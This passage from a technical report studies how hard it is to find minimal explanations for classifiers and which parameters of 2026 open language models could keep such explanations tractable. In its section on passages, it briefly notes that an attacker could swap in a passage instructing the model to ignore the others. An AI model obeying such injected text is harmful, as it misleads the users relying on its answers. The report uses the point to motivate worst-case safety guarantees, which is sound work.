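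The size of the smallest set then depends on how much distortion a user will accept, so any single published size is one point on a curve of size against distortion. Macdonald and colleagues estimated such curves for handwritten digits and for photographs. Their method restored the score fastest when only a few pixels were fixed, although other methods did better on the photographs when more pixels were fixed. For a handwritten 6, their method selected an area at the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. Even these explanations depend on how the network reacts to unusual images, because random draws from a normal distribution seldom look like handwriting.

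### Small sets that mean nothing to a person

Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people. They kept the 5% of pixels that backward selection ranked highest in each CIFAR-10 image and masked the rest. One of their networks classified 94.76% of these images correctly, compared with 95.17% of complete images. Four people who saw 100 such images classified 19.2% correctly, compared with roughly 94% for complete images and 10% for guessing.

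The ImageNet results were similar. The selected pixels were concentrated near the edges of the photographs, although the object is usually near the centre. For a pizza, they followed the outline of the plate and the table behind it, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. These explanations are short and correct for the filler used, but they don't help a person understand why the image shows a pizza.

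Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 5% pixel subsets to test whether a network's confidence on a mostly blank image is meaningful, since such an image is unlike anything the network saw in training. The new networks were nearly as accurate on the corresponding subsets of the test images as ordinary networks were on complete images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns of the dataset.

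That conclusion is probably too strong. A trained network chose which pixels to keep, even in the test images, so the arrangement of the remaining pixels may reveal which class that network predicted. A new network could learn to infer that prediction from the arrangement and so match the first network's accuracy. Networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels cannot do this, and their accuracy was between 50% and 54%. A few scattered pixels carry a lot of information about the class, but probably less than the higher figures suggest.

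The small pixel sets are also specific to one network. Another network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first network's sets correctly. Networks with the same accuracy can therefore need different pixels.

Shorter explanations were not associated with better decisions. Misclassified images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold, even though the networks were less confident about them. Averaging several networks raised accuracy and enlarged the sets. Hiding random pixels during training and testing also enlarged the sets, and it improved accuracy on corrupted images. The shortest explanation is usually preferred on the assumption that people understand it more easily. That is reasonable for a loan application with 12 entries, but people recognised the photographs better when they saw more of the pixels.

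Similarly, in some beer reviews where human readers had marked the sentences describing the aroma, the recurrent network often did not reach the same prediction from those sentences alone. A set that makes sense to people may therefore not be enough for the model.

### Explanations for realistic inputs only

An explanation can also be shorter if it only has to hold for inputs that can occur, as Cooper and Amgoud proposed. In the running example, {z} is enough if 011, its only exception, can never occur. For Simas's digit tree, 15 blocks are necessary over all inputs but only 11 over the recorded ones.

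*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) formalises the restriction to realistic inputs with a *detector*, a second classifier that accepts realistic inputs. A set of features is then sufficient if every accepted input that agrees with x on the set has the same class as x. Every ordinary sufficient reason still qualifies, so the smallest explanation is never larger than without the detector.

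Finding it can become much harder, however. Their results for a detector that is a neural network are:

| Model to explain | Smallest explanation | Every input | Realistic inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Contrastive | P | NP-complete |
| Decision tree | Sufficient | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Perceptron | Contrastive | P | NP-complete |
| Perceptron | Sufficient | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

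Given any neural network g and an input x, the proof builds a tree that outputs 1 only for x, by testing every feature in turn, and a detector that accepts an input if g puts it in a different class from x. The tree then classifies every accepted input differently from x, so a set of features is sufficient for the tree on the accepted inputs exactly when it is a sufficient reason for g. This still holds if the detector also accepts x. Explaining a very simple tree on the inputs a detector accepts is therefore as hard as explaining an arbitrary neural network.

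Finding the smallest change can be hard even when the detector is a perceptron. Suppose the weights are 3, 5, 6 and 9, as in the earlier subset-sum example, the model outputs 1 if the total is at least 14, and the detector accepts totals of at most 14. Without the detector, switching on the two features with the largest weights reverses the decision for 0000. With it, the total must be exactly 14, so finding the smallest change is again a subset-sum problem.

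The complexity does not rise if both the model and the detector are decision trees. We can attach a copy of the detector to each leaf of the opposite class and assign every input the detector rejects to x's class. The result is an ordinary decision tree, and its sufficient reasons for x are exactly the feature sets that suffice when only realistic inputs are considered. Its number of leaves is at most about the product of the two trees' leaf counts.

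The guarantee then depends on the detector. Amir and colleagues note that detecting unrealistic inputs is often harder than the classification task, and they treat the detector as an approximation. If the detector wrongly rejects unusual but real loan applicants, an explanation can fail for those people.

### Unknown minimums and multiple explanations

Exact search is feasible for decision trees, so most of their minimum sizes above are known, but the minimum sizes for image networks are not. A CIFAR-10 image has about 10^87 sets of 51 pixels, and backward selection examines only about 525,000 sets of all sizes, so the published averages are upper bounds on the true minimum for that filler and threshold.

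The size of an explanation with a proof also depends on how precise the proof method is. Bassan and colleagues illustrate one method with a small network and the input (0, 1, 1). They fix the second and third features, let the first vary between 0 and 1, and compute a range for every neuron. The score lies between 46 and 55 for the predicted class and between 15 and 22 for the other class, so the two fixed features are sufficient. Computed ranges can be wider than the true ones, so they can overlap even when the fixed features are sufficient, and the method can then reject a sufficient set.

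One method for explaining larger networks merges neurons that behave alike and widens the ranges to cover the error. A set of features that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original, but the converse can fail, so an early explanation may contain unnecessary features. As the method restores neurons, the explanation shrinks until it is subset-minimal, though not necessarily minimum, for the original network.

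A single size also doesn't show how many explanations a decision has. Carter and colleagues look for more than one by masking each set they find and searching the remaining features, until these no longer support the decision. The resulting sets share no features, and most beer reviews had one or two of them.

Sufficient reasons for trees, by contrast, typically overlap. Two reasons can have no feature in common only if the decision has no necessary features, and the median decision has at least three necessary features in each of the 12 datasets of Audemard and colleagues. For trees that distinguish a 3 from an 8, the median decision has about 14.8 million subset-minimal sufficient reasons. The median number of smallest ones is 32, so even an exact search leaves many equally short explanations to choose from.

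## Which parameters could stay small in today's largest models

The classifiers measured so far take as input a few dozen facts about a person, one image or one review. A large language model can take in about a million tokens at once and has billions or trillions of weights. Each algorithm in the earlier sections is fast only if some quantity stays small, so we can check those quantities in current models to see which algorithms could still run.

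Companies that release a model's weights usually publish its dimensions too. The developer's own announcement (Kimi, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The table takes its figures from Kimi's model card, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Developers of closed models rarely publish such figures. A June 2026 ranking reproduced in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists no parameter counts for the top model, Claude Fable 5.

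| Model | Layers | Width | Longest prompt, in tokens | Vocabulary | Experts per token | Parameters, total and active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 7,168 | 1,048,576 | 160,000 | 16 of 896 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 1 million | 128,000 | 6 of 384 | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 4,096 | 1 million | 128,000 | 6 of 256 | 284 billion, 13 billion |
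| A.X K2 | 61 | 7,168 | 256,000 | 163,840 | 8 of 256 | 688 billion, 33 billion |

All four are transformers. Each layer first moves information between tokens, a step called attention, and then passes each token through a feed-forward network. The width is the number of values that represent one token between layers. The feed-forward part consists of hundreds of separate networks, called experts, and the model picks a few for each token.

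The definitions in this report need a classifier. If a prompt contains a loan application and asks for a yes or a no, we can take the class to be whichever of the two words the model rates as more probable for its next token, so that one run gives one class. But Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning before answering, which makes each run much longer, and the answer can vary if the model picks its tokens at random. Even without random choices, the results can depend on which other requests the hardware processes at the same time. DeepSeek built software to make its results reproducible bit for bit.

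### Tokens and passages

If the features are tokens, n is the length of the prompt, which is far too large to serve as the small parameter. When each token can only be kept or removed, exhaustive search is an FPT algorithm with n as the parameter, but it needs 2^n runs of the model, or about 10^301 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. If each token can also be replaced by any other token in Kimi K3's vocabulary, that prompt has about 10^5204 versions.

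The number of passages can stay small even in the largest models, because the person asking for the explanation chooses it. Suppose the prompt consists of 20 retrieved passages followed by a question. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to keep or delete passages. Testing them all takes about three hours at 100 runs a second, which requires many machines. The results determine every smallest and every subset-minimal explanation of both kinds.

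A program can also avoid most of the reading. If each passage has 500 tokens and an average run contains 10 passages, about a million runs would require reading about 5.2 billion passage tokens. But every set of passages extends a shorter set by one passage at the end. If the program keeps the model's intermediate results for the shorter set, it only has to process the last passage and the question, which reduces the total to about 520 million passage tokens. DeepSeek already stores such intermediate results on disk so that requests with the same beginning can share them.

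The method doesn't extend far beyond 20 passages. Forty passages would need about a trillion runs, or 350 years at the same speed. If a prompt fills Kimi K3's whole context, each of the 20 passages has about 52,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. An explanation that names one of them isn't very informative, but we can split that passage and search again.

These explanations also cover only deletions. Suppose passages 3 and 8 keep the answer at "no" whichever of the others we delete. Somebody could still replace passage 5 with an instruction to ignore the other passages. To rule this out, we would have to consider every possible text for passage 5, and there are about 10^2602 texts of 500 tokens.

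The same budget is enough to test neurons inside a model. Adolfi and colleagues studied whether a model's output stays the same when any k neurons from a given set H are removed, and proved that this problem is in FPT with the size of H as the parameter. If H has 20 neurons, a program can try all of the roughly one million combinations, however many neurons the rest of the model has.

### Deleting or replacing a few tokens

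The user also chooses the limit k on the size of a contrastive explanation. With k = 2 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the flip search needs 1,000 runs for single deletions and 499,500 for pairs, which takes about 83 minutes at 100 runs a second. If no run changes the class, this proves that no deletion of one or two tokens reverses the decision.

The cost rises quickly when tokens can be replaced:

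| Allowed changes to a 1,000-token prompt | Runs | Time at 100 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| Delete up to two tokens | 500,500 | 83 minutes |
| Delete up to three tokens | 167 million | 19 days |
| Replace up to two tokens, 10 alternatives each | 50 million | 6 days |
| Replace one token with any other | 160 million | 19 days |
| Replace up to two tokens with any others | 1.3 × 10^16 | 4 million years |

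Testing ten alternatives per token may be enough to find out whether a different name or amount would have changed the decision. It can't rule out that some unusual string of characters would, and an attacker could use one. Deleting each pair of tokens in turn from a prompt of a million tokens takes about 550 billion runs, each much slower than a run on a short prompt.

A small k helps much less with sufficient reasons. Even if two tokens force the class, an exact check must cover every version of the other 998. Sampling with a margin, as Wäldchen and colleagues proposed, needs about 3,500 runs for each pair of tokens to keep the chance of any mistake below 1%. For all pairs, that is about 1.8 billion runs, or 205 days. The sampled prompts would also be missing about half their words, so the resulting probability would describe text unlike what people write.

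Nothing guarantees that a short explanation exists, either, since a decision about a long contract may really depend on many of its clauses.

### Depth

The models in the table have between 43 and 93 layers, so their depth is small compared with their other parameters. No known algorithm benefits from small depth, because the hardness proofs need only one hidden layer. Harder instances need more neurons in that layer, but no more layers. A network with 93 layers can do the same computation in its first layer and pass the result through the rest.

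Barceló and colleagues' theorem about depth, which covers plain feed-forward networks, lets us infer little from the number of layers in these models. For such networks, finding a contrastive explanation with at most k features is W(Maj)[30]-hard with 93 layers, the depth of Kimi K3, and in W(Maj)[49] with 43 layers, the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Since 30 is below 49, the theorem doesn't establish that the deeper network is harder to explain. It would establish this only if the deeper network had at least 153 layers.

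These theorems are about ReLU networks, but Adolfi and colleagues argue that they also bear on transformers, which contain such networks. The match isn't exact, because the feed-forward layers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 pass one weighted sum through a scaling function and multiply another by the result. A steep enough scaling function behaves almost like a ReLU, though, so we should expect the same hardness.

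When a model reasons before answering, even the depth may not be small. Each new token goes back into the model as input, so a 93-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs through its layers 10,000 times before it answers.

### Width and weight precision

Width would help if the first hidden layer were very narrow and its weights were small whole numbers. An algorithm could then list the weighted totals the layer can reach instead of listing the inputs. Current models meet only the second condition. Kimi K3 stores its weights in a 4-bit format and its neurons' outputs in an 8-bit format. DeepSeek-V4 uses a 4-bit format for its experts, and Google provides versions of Gemma 4 for phones that mix 2-bit and 4-bit weights.

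Precision is the one parameter that developers are making smaller, because doing so saves memory. Google's 31-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes in its original format and 19.2 in a 4-bit one. To see how this affects explanations, suppose that 1,000 tokens can each stay or go, and that every weight is a whole number between −8 and 8. One neuron can then reach at most 8,001 different totals, two neurons can reach 64 million combinations, and three can reach 5 × 10^11. With 78 or more neurons, the bound exceeds 2^1000, the number of possible inputs, so the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to be faster than trying every input. Kimi K3, with a width of 7,168, is far past that point.

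A network can be hard to explain when only its weights or only its number of neurons is small. For example, the hitting-set network has tiny weights but many neurons, and the subset-sum network has two hidden neurons but huge weights. Barceló and colleagues found the same pattern for counting how many ways of filling in the free features lead to class 1. With small whole-number weights, this takes polynomial time for a perceptron, but for MLPs it remains as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

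Real 4-bit weights are also less convenient than small whole numbers. In the format Google uses for its larger models, each block of weights has its own scale, so a program would need a separate total for every block. And attention multiplies values from different tokens, so the tokens do not enter a transformer through a single weighted sum.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts for each token, but this doesn't reduce how much of the model an explanation has to consider. For each token, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses six of the 384 experts in a layer, and there are about 4.3 trillion ways to choose six. In 58 of the 61 layers, the choice depends on the rest of the prompt, so deleting a word can switch a later token to different experts. A program that deletes tokens from a prompt therefore can't determine in advance which experts it will need in those layers. It can do so in the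 first three layers, where a fixed rule picks the experts from the token alone.

### Several models that vote

A language model counts as one voter. Some users ask the same question several times, or ask several models, and take the majority answer, but this seldom involves more than a few dozen votes. Having few voters helps if each voter is simple. For example, when a few decision trees vote and each has few leaves in its rarer class, the circuit theorem applies, since the vote adds only one majority gate. Having few voters doesn't help when each is a neural network, because the problem is already hard for one network. Voting affects the flip search only mildly, since with five models it needs five times as many runs.

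A mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts and passes the sum to the next layer, so there are no separate decisions to count as votes.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train a model in which some quantity is small from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained with most weights forced to zero. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest subnetwork, or *circuit*, that could perform the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with a similar pretraining loss. They were also necessary, since removing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

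*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can each be explained separately, far more than in ordinary models.

The main limit is scale. Sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve that trade-off, but the OpenAI researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 has at least 28,000 times as many. In the post that announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao, whose team developed the method, wrote that sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that the method will probably never be used to train frontier models directly. The team has also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps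 that translate between the two, but calls these results preliminary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked in a comment on Gao's post how the approach would scale to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve many neurons.

None of the theorems in the earlier sections uses the number of nonzero weights as a parameter, and Adolfi and colleagues' long list of parameters does not include it. Limiting the number of connections per neuron would not be enough to make the problem tractable. In the network that represents a decision set, a neuron for a rule with three conditions has only three nonzero weights. The output neuron takes input from all the rule neurons, but it can be replaced by a tree of neurons with two inputs each. Every neuron then has at most three incoming connections, and it is still coNP-hard to check whether the empty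 set is a sufficient reason.

If the connections were also close to a tree, the circuit theorem of Ordyniak and colleagues could cover the whole network, with rank-width as the parameter. This is because a neuron that takes input from only a few others and has a limited number of output values can be replaced by a small group of AND, OR and NOT gates, without a majority gate. But sparse networks can be far from trees. If neurons are connected at random with three neighbours each, the treewidth typically grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Attention makes this worse, because it can link each token to every earlier one.

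Circuits extracted from large models are more promising targets for explanation than the models themselves. If a circuit depends on only ten features, each either on or off, running it on all 1,024 combinations is enough to explain everything it does. That explanation holds for the full model only where the circuit and the model agree.

### Linear probes

Smallest explanations are easy to find for *linear probes* attached to large models. A linear probe is a perceptron whose inputs are the model's *activations*, the values that its neurons or layers output for a given prompt. Researchers train probes to detect, for example, whether a prompt asks for something dangerous. In Kimi K3, a probe on one token's activations after one layer would have 7,168 inputs.

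Activations are numbers rather than bits, but sorting still works if we know the range of each one. For example, a probe might take four activations, each between −1 and 1, and output 1 if their weighted sum is at least 0.

| Activation | Weight | Value | Contribution to the score | Lowest possible contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −2 | 3.8 |
| B | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 |
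| C | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −3 | 3.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The score is 3.1, so the class is 1. With all four activations free, the score could fall to −6.5. Fixing A raises that worst case by 3.8, and fixing C raises it by another 3.3, to 0.6. So A and C are a smallest sufficient reason. B contributes more than C to the score, but A and B are not sufficient because changing C could lower the score far more than changing B. The last column also gives the smallest contrastive explanation, which is A, because changing A to −1 lowers the score by 3.8 and reverses the decision.

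Sorting 7,168 activations takes about a millisecond, but it produces a list of activations, not words. To find which words caused the probe's output, we have to treat the probe and all the layers below it as one classifier whose input is the prompt, which makes the problem hard again. The hitting-set network is an example. Its output neuron is a linear probe on its hidden neurons, so sorting finds the fewest hidden neurons that explain a decision, but finding the fewest input features to change is W[2]-hard.

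The explanation in terms of activations may also be longer than necessary, because it has to hold even for combinations of values that no prompt produces. Requiring it to hold only for realistic combinations can make the search much harder, as Amir and colleagues showed for perceptrons.

### Does worst-case hardness matter for trained networks?

Researchers disagree about how much these hardness results matter for trained models. Some argue that the proofs rely on networks nobody would train, so they are weak evidence about real ones. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and recommend looking for parameters that better describe how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Solvers usually explained large decision trees within a second, although the problem is NP-hard. Training can also make a difference, since transformers trained with sparse weights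 contain small circuits.

The opposing view is that safety claims are about the worst case. If a company states that nothing in a prompt can make its model reveal a password, one exception makes the statement false, and attackers look for exceptions. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far points the other way. They note that circuit-finding methods often disagree with each other, and that some circuits match the model on test data but not elsewhere. They also argue that heuristics can perform only so well on intractable problems, and that people often underestimate this limit.

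*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares two methods of finding circuits in small image networks. Both delete components one at a time as long as the remaining circuit gives nearly the same output as the full network. One method checks this on sampled inputs, while the other uses a verifier to prove it for every input within a small distance of the samples. For the proof, the circuit and the full network are joined so that they read the same input, and the verifier proves that their outputs differ by no more than a set amount.

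| Dataset | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, proof | Sampled circuits that hold in the whole region | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet runway images | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sizes are average numbers of neurons for MNIST and of convolutional filters for the others. The circuits with a proof hold in the whole region by construction. Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed on some input close to those they had passed. The circuits with a proof were only slightly larger, so their main drawback was the longer computing time.

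The experiment supports both sides. Checks on samples missed most of the failures, which is what people who want guarantees worry about. But on these trained networks, the verifier solved problems in minutes that are coNP-hard in general. Hadad and colleagues also looked for the smallest circuits using *blocking sets*, groups of components that no valid circuit can leave out entirely. A smallest circuit is a smallest hitting set for the blocking sets, just as a smallest sufficient reason is a smallest hitting set for the contrastive explanations. Blocking sets with at most three components gave a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs, the circuit found by simple deletion matched this bound, which proves that it was as small as possible.

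This duality needs a condition, because adding components to a valid circuit can make it invalid. Hadad and colleagues therefore also require the circuit to work under every combination of values that the other components could each take on the allowed inputs. Adding components then keeps a valid circuit valid, so trying to delete each component once is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

Nobody can yet run such proofs on a large language model. Hadad and colleagues state that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models, though they are improving quickly. The number of checks is also a problem. Kimi K3 has about 250 million neurons in its experts, so trying to delete each one once would take eight years even at one check a second. A binary search could find a quasi-minimal circuit, as defined by Adolfi and colleagues, in only about 28 checks. Such a circuit contains at least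 one neuron known to be necessary, but it can also contain many unnecessary ones.

Part of the disagreement comes from two different meanings of "worst case". The hardness theorems are about the worst network. If P ≠ NP, or a similar assumption holds, no fast algorithm explains every network correctly. A safety claim is about the worst input to one particular network, and it may be easy to prove even if the general problem is hard. So the theorems do not show that a guarantee for Kimi K3 is impossible, but they do limit an auditor who wants one tool for any model a company might submit.

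### Summary of the parameters

The table applies to a single yes-or-no decision by a large language model, with the values of open models in 2026.

| Quantity | Present value | What a small value would allow | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | up to about 1 million | Exhaustive search | Far too large |
| Passages in the prompt | the user's choice | Exhaustive search, with about a million runs for 20 passages | Small enough, but covers deletions only |
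| Size of a contrastive explanation | the user's choice | Trying all small sets of changes | Practical for two deletions from 1,000 tokens |
| Size of a sufficient reason | unknown | Nothing without a fast way to check each set | A small value does not help enough |
| Depth | 43 to 93 layers | Nothing, because one hidden layer is already hard | Small but no help |
| Width | 4,096 to 7,168 | Counting reachable totals, if the weights are also small | Far too large |
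| Weight precision | 2 to 4 bits for many weights | Counting reachable totals, if the first layer is also narrow | Small but no help in wide networks |
| Number of voting models | usually 1 | The circuit theorem, if each voter is a small tree | Small but no help for neural networks |
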